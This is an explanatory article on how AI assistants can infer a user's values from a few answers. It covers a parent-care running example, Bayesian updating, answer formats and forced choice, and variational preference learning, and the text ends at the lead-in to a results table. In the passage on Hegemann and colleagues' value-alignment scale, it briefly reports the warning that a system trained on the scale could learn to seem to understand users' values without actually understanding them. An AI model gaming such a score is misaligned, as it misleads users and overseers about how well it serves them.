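# Eliciting Human Values from a Few Answers for AI Systems

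## The problem of inferring values from a few answers

Value elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what matters to them, so that someone else can advise them or act for them. A new user of an AI assistant answers only perhaps one to ten questions, and from those answers the assistant has to predict what the user would want in situations the questions didn't cover.

Here, a value is a priority, such as individual choice or family duty, that a person applies across many situations. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as a care home over a live-in nurse. Preferences are evidence about values, but two people can prefer the same care home for different reasons. One may prefer it because her father chose it, and the other because it is close enough for the family to visit every day.

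Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, set up a typical version of the task. Their system picks up to 10 questions from a pool of 131 survey items, sees one respondent's answers, and then predicts eight other answers by the same respondent. Those eight are held-out answers: the person gave them, the system never saw them, and the match between prediction and answer measures how much the system learned. (The respondents had finished the whole survey beforehand, and the system merely uncovers answers one at a time. So the test cannot show whether people answer more carefully when they face fewer questions.)

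Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) define the task more generally in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*. A person has a vector *Y* of answers to a bank of *m* questions. The system observes a few entries of *Y* and must estimate some quantity *Z* = *g*(*Y*), where *g* is a known rule. *Z* might be the answer to an unasked question, a score on a psychological scale, or the decision that would suit the person best. Wang, Wu and Zeevi ask for a probability distribution over *Z* rather than just a best guess. This helps an assistant decide whether to ask another question, which it probably should if it is 55% sure but need not if it is 95% sure.

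### Where the problem comes from

From the 1960s onward, decision analysts asked a single client about trade-offs until they could write a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, with higher scores for better outcomes. This took hours and required patience from the client. Market researchers later adopted conjoint analysis, in which respondents judge products that differ in several attributes at once and the analyst works out how much each attribute matters.

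The idea of choosing each question based on the answers so far comes from educational testing. In the Rasch model, a simple test model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability and the item's difficulty. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, shows that the most informative item under this model is one the person has an even chance of getting right. Classical adaptive tests usually measure very few traits, which Wang and colleagues consider too restrictive when answers vary in many ways at once. Their objection seems right for values, because someone can be traditional about family and liberal about immigration.

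Language models made it possible to hold the interview in ordinary language. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 spend five minutes asking people questions or inventing cases for them to judge, then compared the model's predictions with each person's decisions on held-out cases. The interviews often drew out more useful information than prompts users wrote or examples they labelled. Li and colleagues also defined the goal in a way that covers the older methods, as minimising a weighted sum of the user's effort and the gap between the system's decisions and the user's own.

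### Why the answers are few

Wang and colleagues say that fatigue, privacy and cost limit questioning. A new user also has no history, which researchers on recommender systems call a cold start. Some decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging care for a parent, come up rarely. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, study flat hunting, where people look at a handful of options before they commit to one. A shop or an entertainment service, by contrast, collects abundant clicks, purchases and ratings.

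People tend to answer long questionnaires worse, which limits how much adding questions can help. As the task goes on, respondents take less care and settle for an answer that will do, which survey researchers call satisficing. *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length* reports a cross-national experiment with questions from the European Social Survey, which found lower data quality for questions that came later in the interview. The extreme case is careless responding, where people do not properly read the question, so that, as *More than just noise* puts it, the answer does not reflect their actual standing. Some give the same answer to every question on a page. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes a small study that ran for many months, in which people hurried to lighten the burden and their answers became more neutral over time. This drift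 is particularly bad for value elicitation because it makes a tired person with firm convictions look like a person with none.

The evidence on questionnaire length is mixed, though. *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a review, reports a trial in Malawi that randomly assigned people to questionnaires of 10, 20 or 30 minutes and found no difference in skipped questions or in the rounding of ages. In an Ethiopian trial, researchers moved a set of nutrition questions about 15 minutes later in the call, and the share of respondents who reported a minimally diverse diet fell by 28 percent. Recalling what one ate is hard mental work, and so is weighing a parent's needs against one's own career. Asking value questions later in an interview therefore probably changes the answers too, but neither trial tested such questions.

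The few answers a system gets may also be unreliable. *Zero party data between hype and hope*, which examines the questionnaires companies use for personalization, points out that even short ones can prompt inaccurate responses, and that the wording affects what people report.

### Why a large set of pooled ratings does not help much

AI developers already train language models on large collections of ratings, in which many people compare possible outputs. This works well when the raters share a standard, because their individual errors cancel out. It is much less useful for inferring a new user's view on a question where people disagree. If a million ratings show that 60% of people put individual choice before family duty, that figure is almost exact, but the system still can't reliably predict which one the next user puts first.

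Li and colleagues chose test domains with no single correct answer that a model could have learned from its training text, such as which articles a person wants to read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Knowing a person's age, country or religion helps somewhat in predicting their answers, but these facts describe a group rather than the particular person. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) therefore tested models on individuals instead of groups, using the answers of some 93,000 survey respondents.

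Pooled ratings are also tied to particular outputs on particular tasks. Xu and colleagues argue that values generalise better. On their reading of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, people across cultures largely share one structure of values and differ in the priority they give each part, so a system need not relearn the user's values for each new task. This is partly an assumption, since they also cite findings that values correlate only modestly with behaviour, and that general moral values predict everyday conduct less well than context-specific values. Predicting held-out survey answers well is only a proxy for advising someone well.

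### A running example

An assistant advises adults on care for an ageing parent. Of the people it serves, 60% put individual choice first, meaning that everyone involved, including the parent, decides for themselves how to live. The other 40% put family duty first. The assistant can ask short questions with two possible answers, one favouring choice and the other duty. One such question is whether a daughter should turn down a job abroad if her father needs daily help. Each answer matches the person's priority with probability 0.8. Among people with the same priority, answers to different questions are independent.

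The prior is the probability distribution over a person's values before that person has answered anything, which is 60/40 in this example. It is a population prior because it comes from other people. The likelihood is the probability of a given answer if the person held given values. A "duty" answer has likelihood 0.8 if the person belongs to the duty camp and 0.2 if not. The posterior is the distribution after the person has answered, computed from the prior and the likelihood with Bayes' rule.

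The 0.8 probability allows for carelessness, ambiguous wording and honest exceptions. For example, someone who puts family duty first may still tell the daughter to take the job because her brother lives next door to their father. A member of the duty camp who answers three questions therefore gives three "duty" answers only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The same number limits how accurate any method can be. A system that had correctly identified everyone's camp would still predict only 80% of held-out answers correctly. A system that asked nothing and always predicted "choice" would get 56% right (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so asking questions can add at most 24 percentage points. Xu and colleagues work with a similar limit on Food2D, a set of simulated food preferences, where noise limits accuracy to 66% even for a method that is given each simulated user's true tastes. With real respondents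 the limit is unknown, which makes a raw accuracy figure hard to judge.

Two simplifying assumptions are doubtful. The first is that answers are independent, which Wang and colleagues also assume and call a simplification. Anything unusual about a case would affect both answers to two questions about the same daughter and the same job, so the second answer would add less information than the first. The second assumption is that answers about care depend only on which camp a person is in. Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka (2024), in *Formal long-term care, individualisation and filial responsibility*, analysed attitudes in 21 EU countries to the claim that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. People tended to reject the claim where public care was plentiful and good, and these two features accounted for 71% of the variation between countries. A "no"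 may therefore reflect good public care as much as low regard for family. They also discuss the difference between feeling obliged to help a parent and wanting to, which a question about duty alone would miss.

### Measuring how split people are

A contested value is one on which a population divides substantially, so that the commonest answer is wrong for many people. The usual measure of the division is entropy. For a question with two answers, where a share *p* of people give the first, it is

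*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, at an even split. Xu and colleagues count an item as contested when its entropy exceeds 0.6 nats on two of their three datasets. Solving *H*(*p*) = 0.6 gives *p* ≈ 0.71, so a two-way question qualifies when the split is closer than about 71 to 29. (On the third dataset, a US survey of opinions and world beliefs called PrimeX, they use 0.65 nats, or roughly 65 to 35.)

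Much of the test data in this field comes from the World Values Survey, an academic programme that has questioned people in over 120 countries in waves since 1981 (Center for Political Studies, *World Values Survey* page). Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, put 290 questions to 94,728 participants in 64 countries or territories (*WorldValuesBench*, 2024).

One of those questions, whether it is a child's duty to take care of an ill parent, fits the running example. In the German data, which a survey catalogue lists as IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), 730 respondents agreed, 553 disagreed and 230 did neither. In the IHSN entry for China, 2,981 agreed and 29 disagreed. These are raw case counts, not population estimates, but the gap is too wide for that to matter here. The table leaves out respondents who took neither side.

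| Split on a two-way question | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 50 to 50 | 0.69 |
| 730 to 553 (Germany, duty to an ill parent) | 0.68 |
| 60 to 40 (running example) | 0.67 |
| 71 to 29 (threshold) | 0.60 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.33 |
| 2,981 to 29 (China, duty to an ill parent) | 0.05 |

People in China answer this question almost unanimously, while people in Germany disagree on it, so how contested a question is depends on the population. An assistant could therefore predict a user's answer well without asking in China, but not in Germany.

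Entropy is also quite flat near the middle, so 0.6 nats is a looser standard than it sounds. For a two-option item at the threshold, always predicting the most common answer is right 71% of the time. The standard is even looser with three options, where the maximum rises to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, so a split of 80%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 0.64 nats and would count as contested. This affects few items, since only 9 of the 226 that Xu and colleagues took from the survey have three options. They lose more information by splitting longer scales at the midpoint, which groups people who strongly agree with people who barely agree.

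### One person or a whole population

An assistant helping a particular daughter needs an estimate of her values, while a developer choosing the assistant's default behavior, or a ministry planning care services, needs an estimate of how values are distributed in the population.

Estimating how a population splits and identifying one person's camp require different data. If 10,000 people in the running example each answer one question, about 56% will give the "choice" answer. Anyone who knows that answers match camps with probability 0.8 can calculate the true 60% from that figure, but a single answer leaves real doubt about which camp any one person is in. If one person answers ten questions instead, her camp will usually be clear, but the 60/40 split will be as uncertain as before.

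## Deciding what to ask about and in what form

An assistant can ask a user about general values ("How important is it to you that families look after their own?"), about concrete cases ("Should a daughter turn down a job abroad if her father needs daily help?") or about its own outputs ("Which of these two replies helped you more?"). A designer who gets at most ten answers can't cover all three properly.

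*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handles a teacher's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant politely refuses in the teacher's name because she has refused such requests before, for the sake of consistency. But she would have said yes this time, because the emergency was serious enough for care to outweigh consistency. The assistant got this wrong because none of her past choices showed what could outweigh consistency.

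Hegemann and colleagues also place goals between values and preferences. A goal is what a person wants to achieve in a particular situation, such as keeping her father in his own flat this winter. The same goal can serve different values, so an assistant may learn the goal without learning the value behind it.

### General values, concrete cases or outputs

Many AI researchers don't say what they mean by values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say which people's values they meant. The 82% is probably inflated because they drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works. Three of these works are about training models on human feedback, so papers that cite them can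 be expected to work with preferences.

The 79% is also less reliable than it looks. Two co-authors read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Their average kappa on this question was only 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, though kappa does tend to be low when most papers get the same answer. They agreed 86% of the time on preferences versus principles, with a kappa of 0.47.

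Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that using preferences as a stand-in for values leaves out what those values mean. For example, two people can rank the same care home first for different reasons, and the rankings won't show the difference. The paper also argues that a person's values may not fit on one common scale.

A general value bears on many decisions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so a single answer about it could in principle inform many predictions. But people's answers to questions about their values don't match their conduct very well. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) say that direct questions about values often bring incomplete and hypothetical answers, and that priorities shift with the situation. For example, someone may put freedom above safety in general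 but reverse the order during a pandemic.

Some stated values predict behaviour better than others. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) recounts an earlier study by Bardi and Schwartz, in which tradition, stimulation and hedonism had stronger links with behaviour than benevolence, security, achievement and conformity. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes the link in the same study as strong for tradition and marginal for security. The difference matters for parent care because "family duty" mixes tradition with benevolence and conformity. A question about keeping up family traditions may therefore predict behaviour better than a question about being a caring person.

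Skimina and colleagues explain part of the gap by separating what matters to a person in general from what matters to her at a given moment. They contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week and asked what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values was to them during it. Across 9,416 reported acts, the values people rated as important in the moment were meaningfully related to what they were doing. But people rated the values just after acting, so some of the ratings may be justifications. The review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* similarly concludes that a value can affect behaviour only when something activates it.

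Weak average correlations between values and behaviour can also understate the link for a particular person. Skimina and colleagues discuss behaviours that people perform out of opposite values. One son moves his mother to a care home because he thinks it his duty to keep her safe, and another does it to get his own life back. Both act on their values, but across people like them the correlation between valuing duty and choosing a care home is roughly zero.

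Questions about concrete cases avoid some of this. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about hypothetical situations and chose between two options that expressed different values. People's values predicted their choices, but not once the researchers controlled for how attractive each option seemed. Values presumably influenced the choice by making one option more attractive. If so, an assistant that can ask how attractive each option seems won't predict that choice any better by also asking about values, though asking about values might help it predict a different choice.

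A person's answer about a concrete case may also depend on one of its details, such as a brother who lives next door. Liscio and colleagues therefore recommend asking people why they chose their answers. They cite a method that estimates a person's priorities from both choices and written reasons, and gives precedence to the values in the reasons.

Answers to questions about outputs are the easiest to collect, because the user has the reply in front of her and need not imagine it. They are also the hardest to interpret, because she may prefer one reply to another just because it is shorter. Smart and colleagues add that many datasets of this kind contain largely nonsensical conversations, in which raters pick the less absurd of two replies.

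Hegemann and colleagues offer a better way to ask about outputs, although it measures the system rather than the user. Their scale has 13 statements, which users rate from 1 to 5 after seeing an AI system at work. Eight cover whether the system seems to understand the user's values, and five cover whether its actions reflect them. In one test, some people saw a travel assistant plan a trip to London, England, while others saw it plan the trip for London, Ontario, by mistake. The two groups' scores differed by 0.96 standard deviations for actions and 0.45 for understanding. The participants came from the US and the UK and watched or read about scenarios instead of using the systems. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn to appear to understand users' values without understanding them.

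If an assistant can ask only a few questions, the best default is probably to ask about concrete cases close to the decisions ahead, and to ask for the user's reasons on at least one of them. A general question is worth adding if those decisions will vary widely. Ratings of outputs are more useful later, to check whether the assistant has understood the user.

### Answer formats

The designer also has to choose how people may answer. The table lists the main options.

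| Format | What the answer reveals | What stays hidden | Cost to the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice between two options | Which way the person leans | How strongly; whether she is torn or doesn't care | Low, except in painful cases |
| Rating scale | Strength of each stated view | Priorities, if she rates everything "very important" | Low per item |
| Ranking | The order of all the items | The size of the gaps; ties | Rises quickly with the length of the list |
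| Trade-off in money or time | How much of one thing she would give up for another | How far income or free time drives the figure | High |
| Free text | Reasons, conditions, considerations the designer missed | Anything she doesn't think to mention | High |
| "It depends" | That no single answer fits the case as described | What it depends on, without a follow-up | Very low |
| "I do not know" | That she has no answer ready | Whether she is torn, indifferent, uninformed or tired | Very low |

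People use rating scales differently, so ratings are less precise than they look. Smart and colleagues considered using a graded scale for their own reading of the 94 papers but dropped it because they worried about calibration. Long lists of items to rate can also make people careless. Hegemann and colleagues asked people to rate 106 statements and discarded 88 responses (14.5%) for failed attention checks, implausible speed or long runs of identical answers.

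All five of the final statements about actions are worded negatively ("led me away from what I wanted"), while all eight about understanding are worded positively. Some people respond differently to negative statements whatever the topic, so part of the split between the two scores may come from the wording.

Ranking gives many pairwise comparisons in one answer. A ranking of five values implies ten comparisons, and a ranking of ten implies 45. Ranking also shows the values' relative priority, which is what the assistant needs. But few people will weigh all 45 pairs, so the middle of a long ranking is likely to be noisy.

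Money trade-offs are attractive because they put different concerns in one unit, but the same sum matters more to some people than to others. Giving up 300 euros a month to live near their father is a much larger sacrifice for a care worker than for a surgeon. Time is somewhat fairer, although giving up an hour is easier for a retired daughter than for one with two jobs. Some people will also refuse to put a price on family duty. The assistant can learn a lot from that refusal, but a form that accepts only a number will record it as a missing answer.

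Free text is the only format in the table that lets users raise something the designer did not think of. Li and colleagues relied on this in the interviews they ran with GPT-4. But someone then has to turn the text into something a system can use. For example, a user who writes "treat my brother and me fairly" might mean equal hours or equal sacrifice, and she may not have decided which.

### What forced choice does to a person with several priorities

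Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who has several priorities and no fixed formula for settling conflicts between them. The person judges decision rules, which pick an output, such as which patient gets a kidney, for every possible case. Every rule has a score *u*ⱼ on each priority *j*. Each priority has a weight *ω*ⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. In a pairwise comparison, the person has to pick option A or option B for a single case.

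In that case, some priorities favour A and others B. Let *s*⁺ be the weighted support for A and *s*⁻ the weighted support for B. Their sum *r* = *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ measures how much the case matters to the person, and their difference *κ* = *s*⁺ − *s*⁻ measures how far A leads. With two thresholds, *τ*ᵣ and *τ*ₖ, the person is

- indifferent if *r* < *τ*ᵣ,
- torn if *r* ≥ *τ*ᵣ but |*κ*| < *τ*ₖ*r*,
- decided otherwise.

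Suppose a user gives family duty a weight of 0.5, individual choice 0.4 and money 0.1, and both thresholds are 0.25. For the daughter with the job offer, duty fully supports turning it down, choice fully supports taking it, and the pay is the same either way. Then *r* = 0.9 and the lead is 0.1, which is less than 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the user is torn. If the weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the lead would be 0.5 and the user would have a clear answer.

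Most researchers fit forced choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a single score and the chance of choosing an option rises with its lead over the other option's score. Flanigan and Si prove that this model and its close relatives are the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and every priority can be used to judge each case on its own. A learner using Bradley–Terry would treat the torn user as someone who leans slightly towards duty and sometimes makes mistakes. At the noise level Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, it would predict that she says "turn it down" 73% of the time.

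Some ordinary priorities fail the requirement that every priority can be used to judge each case on its own. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to parent care, an assistant has to divide two weeks of paid respite care between a sister and a brother who both look after their father. The user puts a weight of 0.9 on neither of them going without a break and 0.1 on favouring the sister. The assistant asks who should get the first week. If the brother gets the second week, it is fair to give the first to the sister, and if the sister gets the second, it is fair to give the first to the brother. These two possibilities cancel out, so the answer reflects only the small preference for the sister. The same happens when the assistant asks about the second week.

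The assistant concludes that the sister should have both weeks. By the user's own weights, that plan scores 0.10, while giving them one week each scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that more questions of this kind can't fix the problem, because a user who cares nothing about fairness would give the same answers. The proof assumes that people weigh every possible outcome in the other cases equally. A real user might instead assume that the brother gets the next week. Her answer would then contain some information about fairness, but the assistant would probably misread it. Asking directly about the whole plan ("both weeks to one of them, or one each?") avoids this problem.

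#### The simulations

Flanigan and Si then set such priorities aside and simulated what happens when torn or indifferent people have to choose anyway. The task was to pick one of five candidates, each described by five features. Each of the 40 simulated people had a weight for every feature and, when they had no clear answer, resolved the question in one of three ways. A learning program chose informative pairs to ask about and assumed throughout that the answers followed Bradley–Terry. The loss in the table is the value a person forgoes when the choice follows the learned weights, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

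| How people chose when undecided | Average loss | Loss on the worst possible decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their top decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, even though the estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. So forced choice is tolerable if the assistant only needs to make decent everyday decisions. It is riskier if the assistant tells the user what she values, or if a single bad decision would be serious, as it might be when choosing a care home.

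These figures may overstate how well forced choice works. Flanigan and Si drew the weights from a distribution in which the largest of the five averages at least 0.6 of the total, so most of their simulated people had one dominant priority. Someone evenly divided between duty and choice would be undecided more often.

In a second set of simulations, people could say that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014. When people were forced to choose, it was 0.16 after the same number of questions, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34. Letting people say whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference. Forced choice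 did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything.

There are limits to what a designer can take from this. Twenty-five questions is more than twice what a new user is likely to answer. Even with forced choice, the average loss after 25 questions was only 1.2%, against 0.03% with the undecided option. The simulated people also reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

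Flanigan and Si cite earlier studies as evidence that people are sometimes undecided and can say so. In experiments on kidney allocation, participants frequently used an "undecided" option when they had one, and in experiments on moral dilemmas, many reported feeling conflicted. Flanigan and Si also searched the transcripts of 20 existing interviews about kidney allocation, each with three comparisons, for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on two or more of the three questions. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People talking through a life-and-death choice may well hesitate more than people tapping a button, so these numbers probably overstate how often users of an assistant would be undecided.

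#### Is forced choice at least quick and consistent?

People usually defend forced choice as quick and say it gives consistent data. It probably is quick for easy cases, but Flanigan and Si did not time anyone, and a torn person may take longer to choose between two buttons than among three. The data are consistent in that every user answers in the same form, which makes answers easy to compare.

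But a person who answers consistently has not necessarily answered accurately. In the simulations, the people who always picked the candidate most like themselves were perfectly consistent when undecided, and they caused the largest losses. The coin-flippers were the least consistent and caused the smallest average loss, because random errors tend to cancel out and a steady bias doesn't. (Whether people give the same answer when asked again is a separate matter, which belongs with revised answers.)

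### One question in three formats

A daughter has been offered a two-year job abroad, and her father needs daily help. An assistant is trying to find out what its user thinks she should do.

When a user clicks "turn it down" in a forced choice, her answer shows only that she leans that way in this case. She may put family duty first, or she may distrust paid carers, and the answer doesn't show whether she found the question hard. Asking more questions only partly solves this, because a user who is evenly torn and picks at random will give the same answer to three such questions a quarter of the time, and will then seem to have a firm view.

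Suppose instead that the assistant adds an "it depends" button with a line for the reason, and the user writes "on whether he wants her to go". The assistant now knows that the father's wishes matter to the user. In the running example, that points towards individual choice, which includes the parent's choice. Treating "it depends" as halfway between choice and duty would have misrepresented her view. Flanigan and Si's model doesn't cover this kind of answer, because the user lacks a fact about the case rather than being torn or indifferent. The assistant still doesn't know what she would say if the father wanted his daughter to stay, but it can find out with one more question.

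The assistant could ask about the trade-off in terms of time: "What is the longest job abroad the daughter should accept?" If the user says six months, the assistant learns that she gives neither the career nor the daily help absolute priority, and it has a figure to compare with other people's. It doesn't learn the reason for the figure, which might be that a brother can cover for six months. It also can't assume that the user would make a similar trade in money, or for a father with a different illness. An answer of "zero" would be particularly hard to interpret, because it could mean a very strong sense of duty or an objection to bargaining over duty.

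The choice with an "it depends" button is probably the best first question of the three. Users with a clear view can answer it with one click, and only the others have to write anything. The time question makes more sense later, once it is clear that the user would accept some absence, but not how much.

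## Turning answers into a probability distribution over values

Suppose a user of the parent-care assistant says that the daughter should turn down the job abroad. The assistant has to combine this answer with what it believed about the user beforehand, and Bayes' rule shows how. For each set of values *v* that the user might hold, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of *v* by the likelihood of the answer *y*. It then divides by the sum of these products, so that the results add up to 1:

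*P*(*v* | *y*) = *P*(*y* | *v*) *P*(*v*) / Σ *P*(*y* | *v*′) *P*(*v*′),

where the sum runs over every possible *v*′. The running example has only two possibilities, and the posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next.

| Step | Family-duty camp | Individual-choice camp | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Times likelihood of a "duty" answer (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
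| Posterior after one "duty" answer | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Times likelihood of a second "duty" answer | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Posterior after two "duty" answers | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |

The sums 0.44 and 0.64 are the probabilities that the assistant gave to each "duty" answer before it came.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds of duty against choice are 2 to 3. Each "duty" answer multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so they become 8 to 3 after one such answer and 32 to 3 after two. Each "choice" answer divides them by 4, so one answer of each kind, in either order, returns the odds to 2 to 3.

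If we are 91% sure that someone belongs to the duty camp, the probability that her third answer is also "duty" is 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75. This is lower than 91% because even a member of the duty camp answers "choice" one time in five.

### Where the likelihood comes from

The running example simply assumes the 0.8. A working system usually calculates likelihoods from a choice model, which links a person's values to the options in front of her. In the most common version, the utility of option A is a weighted sum of its attributes,

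*u*(A) = *w*₁*r*₁(A) + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ(A),

where *r*ⱼ(A) measures how well A does on attribute *j* and *w*ⱼ how much the person cares about it. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in utility into the probability that she picks A over B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*u*(A) − *u*(B)])).

The noise parameter *β* controls how reliably a user picks the option with the higher utility. Suppose she gives duty a weight of 0.6 and choice 0.4. Turning the job down scores 1 on duty and 0 on choice, and taking it scores the reverse, so the difference in utility is 0.2. She then says "turn it down" 55% of the time if *β* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. If *β* is 0, she picks at random. Under this model, people make most of their mistakes when the options have similar utilities, which is realistic.

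Choices alone can't distinguish strong feelings from careful answering, because doubling every weight changes the probabilities exactly as doubling *β* does. The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that scores of 100 and 50 imply the same choices as scores of 50 and 0. They replace each option's score with the probability, between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer it to other options. This puts all users on one scale, but it doesn't show whether duty matters more to one user than to another.

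For more than two options, the usual choice is the multinomial logit model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two:

*P*(*k*) = exp(*βu*(*k*)) / Σ exp(*βu*(*j*)), summed over all options *j*.

The formula handles near-duplicate options badly. If a user likes a care home and a live-in nurse equally, it gives each a probability of one half. If the choice also includes a second care home almost identical to the first, it gives each of the three options one third. A real user would probably still pick the nurse about half the time. The assistant would therefore underestimate how likely the user is to answer "nurse", and would overestimate how much that answer reveals.

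### Several answers, and when they aren't independent

In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the likelihood of a set of answers by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of each answer. They contrast this with older methods that treat each answer as a strict constraint and discard all weights that contradict it. With those methods, one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the person's true weights. A Bayesian update only makes those weights less probable, and later answers can raise their probability again.

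Multiplying is correct only if the answers are independent given the person's values, which Wang, Liu and colleagues state as an assumption. The assumption fails when the assistant asks the same question in two wordings. Suppose it asks whether the daughter should turn down the job, and later whether it would be wrong for her to accept it. A user who said "turn it down" because she pictured a father with no other relatives will picture the same father again. If the second answer always repeats the first, it adds no information, so the probability of the duty camp should stay at 0.73, but multiplying raises it to 0.91.

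In a milder case, the user repeats her first answer half the time and thinks afresh the other half. Two "duty" answers then have a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the duty camp and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in the choice camp, and the correct posterior is 0.80. The error grows quickly with more rewordings. With ten copies of one "duty" answer, the calculated odds would be about 700,000 to 1. A designer can count closely related questions as one, or add a term to the model for whatever they share.

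### Three ways to represent a person

#### A few types

The running example sorts people into two types, which keeps the arithmetic exact and the result easy to explain but leaves out people who hold both values. If a user cares equally about duty and choice and gives five answers of each kind, the posterior returns to the prior of 0.40. With six "duty" answers and four "choice" answers, it reaches 0.91, and the assistant confidently misclassifies her as the duty type. Adding more types helps, such as a third for people who weigh the two values equally.

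#### A vector of weights

The assistant can estimate the weights *w* themselves instead of types, and describe its uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian has a mean and a variance for each weight, and covariances that let an answer about one value shift the estimate of another. If people who value duty also tend to value tradition, an answer that favors duty raises the estimated weights of both.

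One answer moves such an estimate only a little. Let *x* be *β* times the difference in utility between turning the job down and taking it, and let the prior for *x* have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After one "duty" answer, the Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.90. After a second, independent "duty" answer to an equally informative question, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

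A Gaussian prior and a Bradley–Terry likelihood don't produce a Gaussian posterior, so the system has to approximate the posterior. It can draw many samples from the true posterior, which is accurate but slow, or use variational inference, which searches for the simple distribution closest to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues use variational inference and report updates in under a second. The Gaussian's single peak is a more serious limitation. If the population divides into two camps, a Gaussian prior puts the most probability between them, where few people are.

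#### A learned latent vector

Both representations need a designer to name the values in advance. In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a neural network learns its own representation from many people's choices. An encoder takes the comparisons a user has answered and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over a latent vector *z*, a list of numbers without assigned meanings. A decoder takes *z* and an option and outputs a score. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the scores of two options into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

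Training adjusts both networks together to maximise

average log-probability of the user's choices − *k* × KL(posterior, prior).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's posterior is from a standard Gaussian prior, and *k* sets the size of this penalty. Once trained, the encoder turns a new user's answers into a posterior in one step, without further training. This posterior is an approximation learned from other people, so it may be inaccurate for a user unlike them.

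The method aims to fix a problem with training one scoring model for all users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. A shared model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user.

Poddar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who each judged replies by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They removed comparisons on which all the users agreed. The method clearly beat a single model shared by all users, and still did so when they reversed 25% of the answers it saw from a new user. When they reversed 50%, the advantage disappeared, as expected, because the answers no longer carried any information.

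Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder can stop carrying information about the user. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in other models of this type. The decoder can often score replies fairly well from their text alone, and ignoring *z* reduces the penalty to zero. Every user then gets the same posterior, and the system becomes a shared model with no outward sign of the change. With four types of user, this happened on both language models at all three penalty sizes they tried.

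Their remedy pairs each user with an imaginary opposite who reverses all her choices. They run the reversed choices through the encoder as well, and add a training penalty unless the mean of *z* changes sign while the variance stays the same. They also changed how the system shapes the posterior and how the decoder uses *z*. The table gives the share of choices predicted correctly, with GPT-2 results from Poddar and colleagues and Llama results from Kim and Kim.

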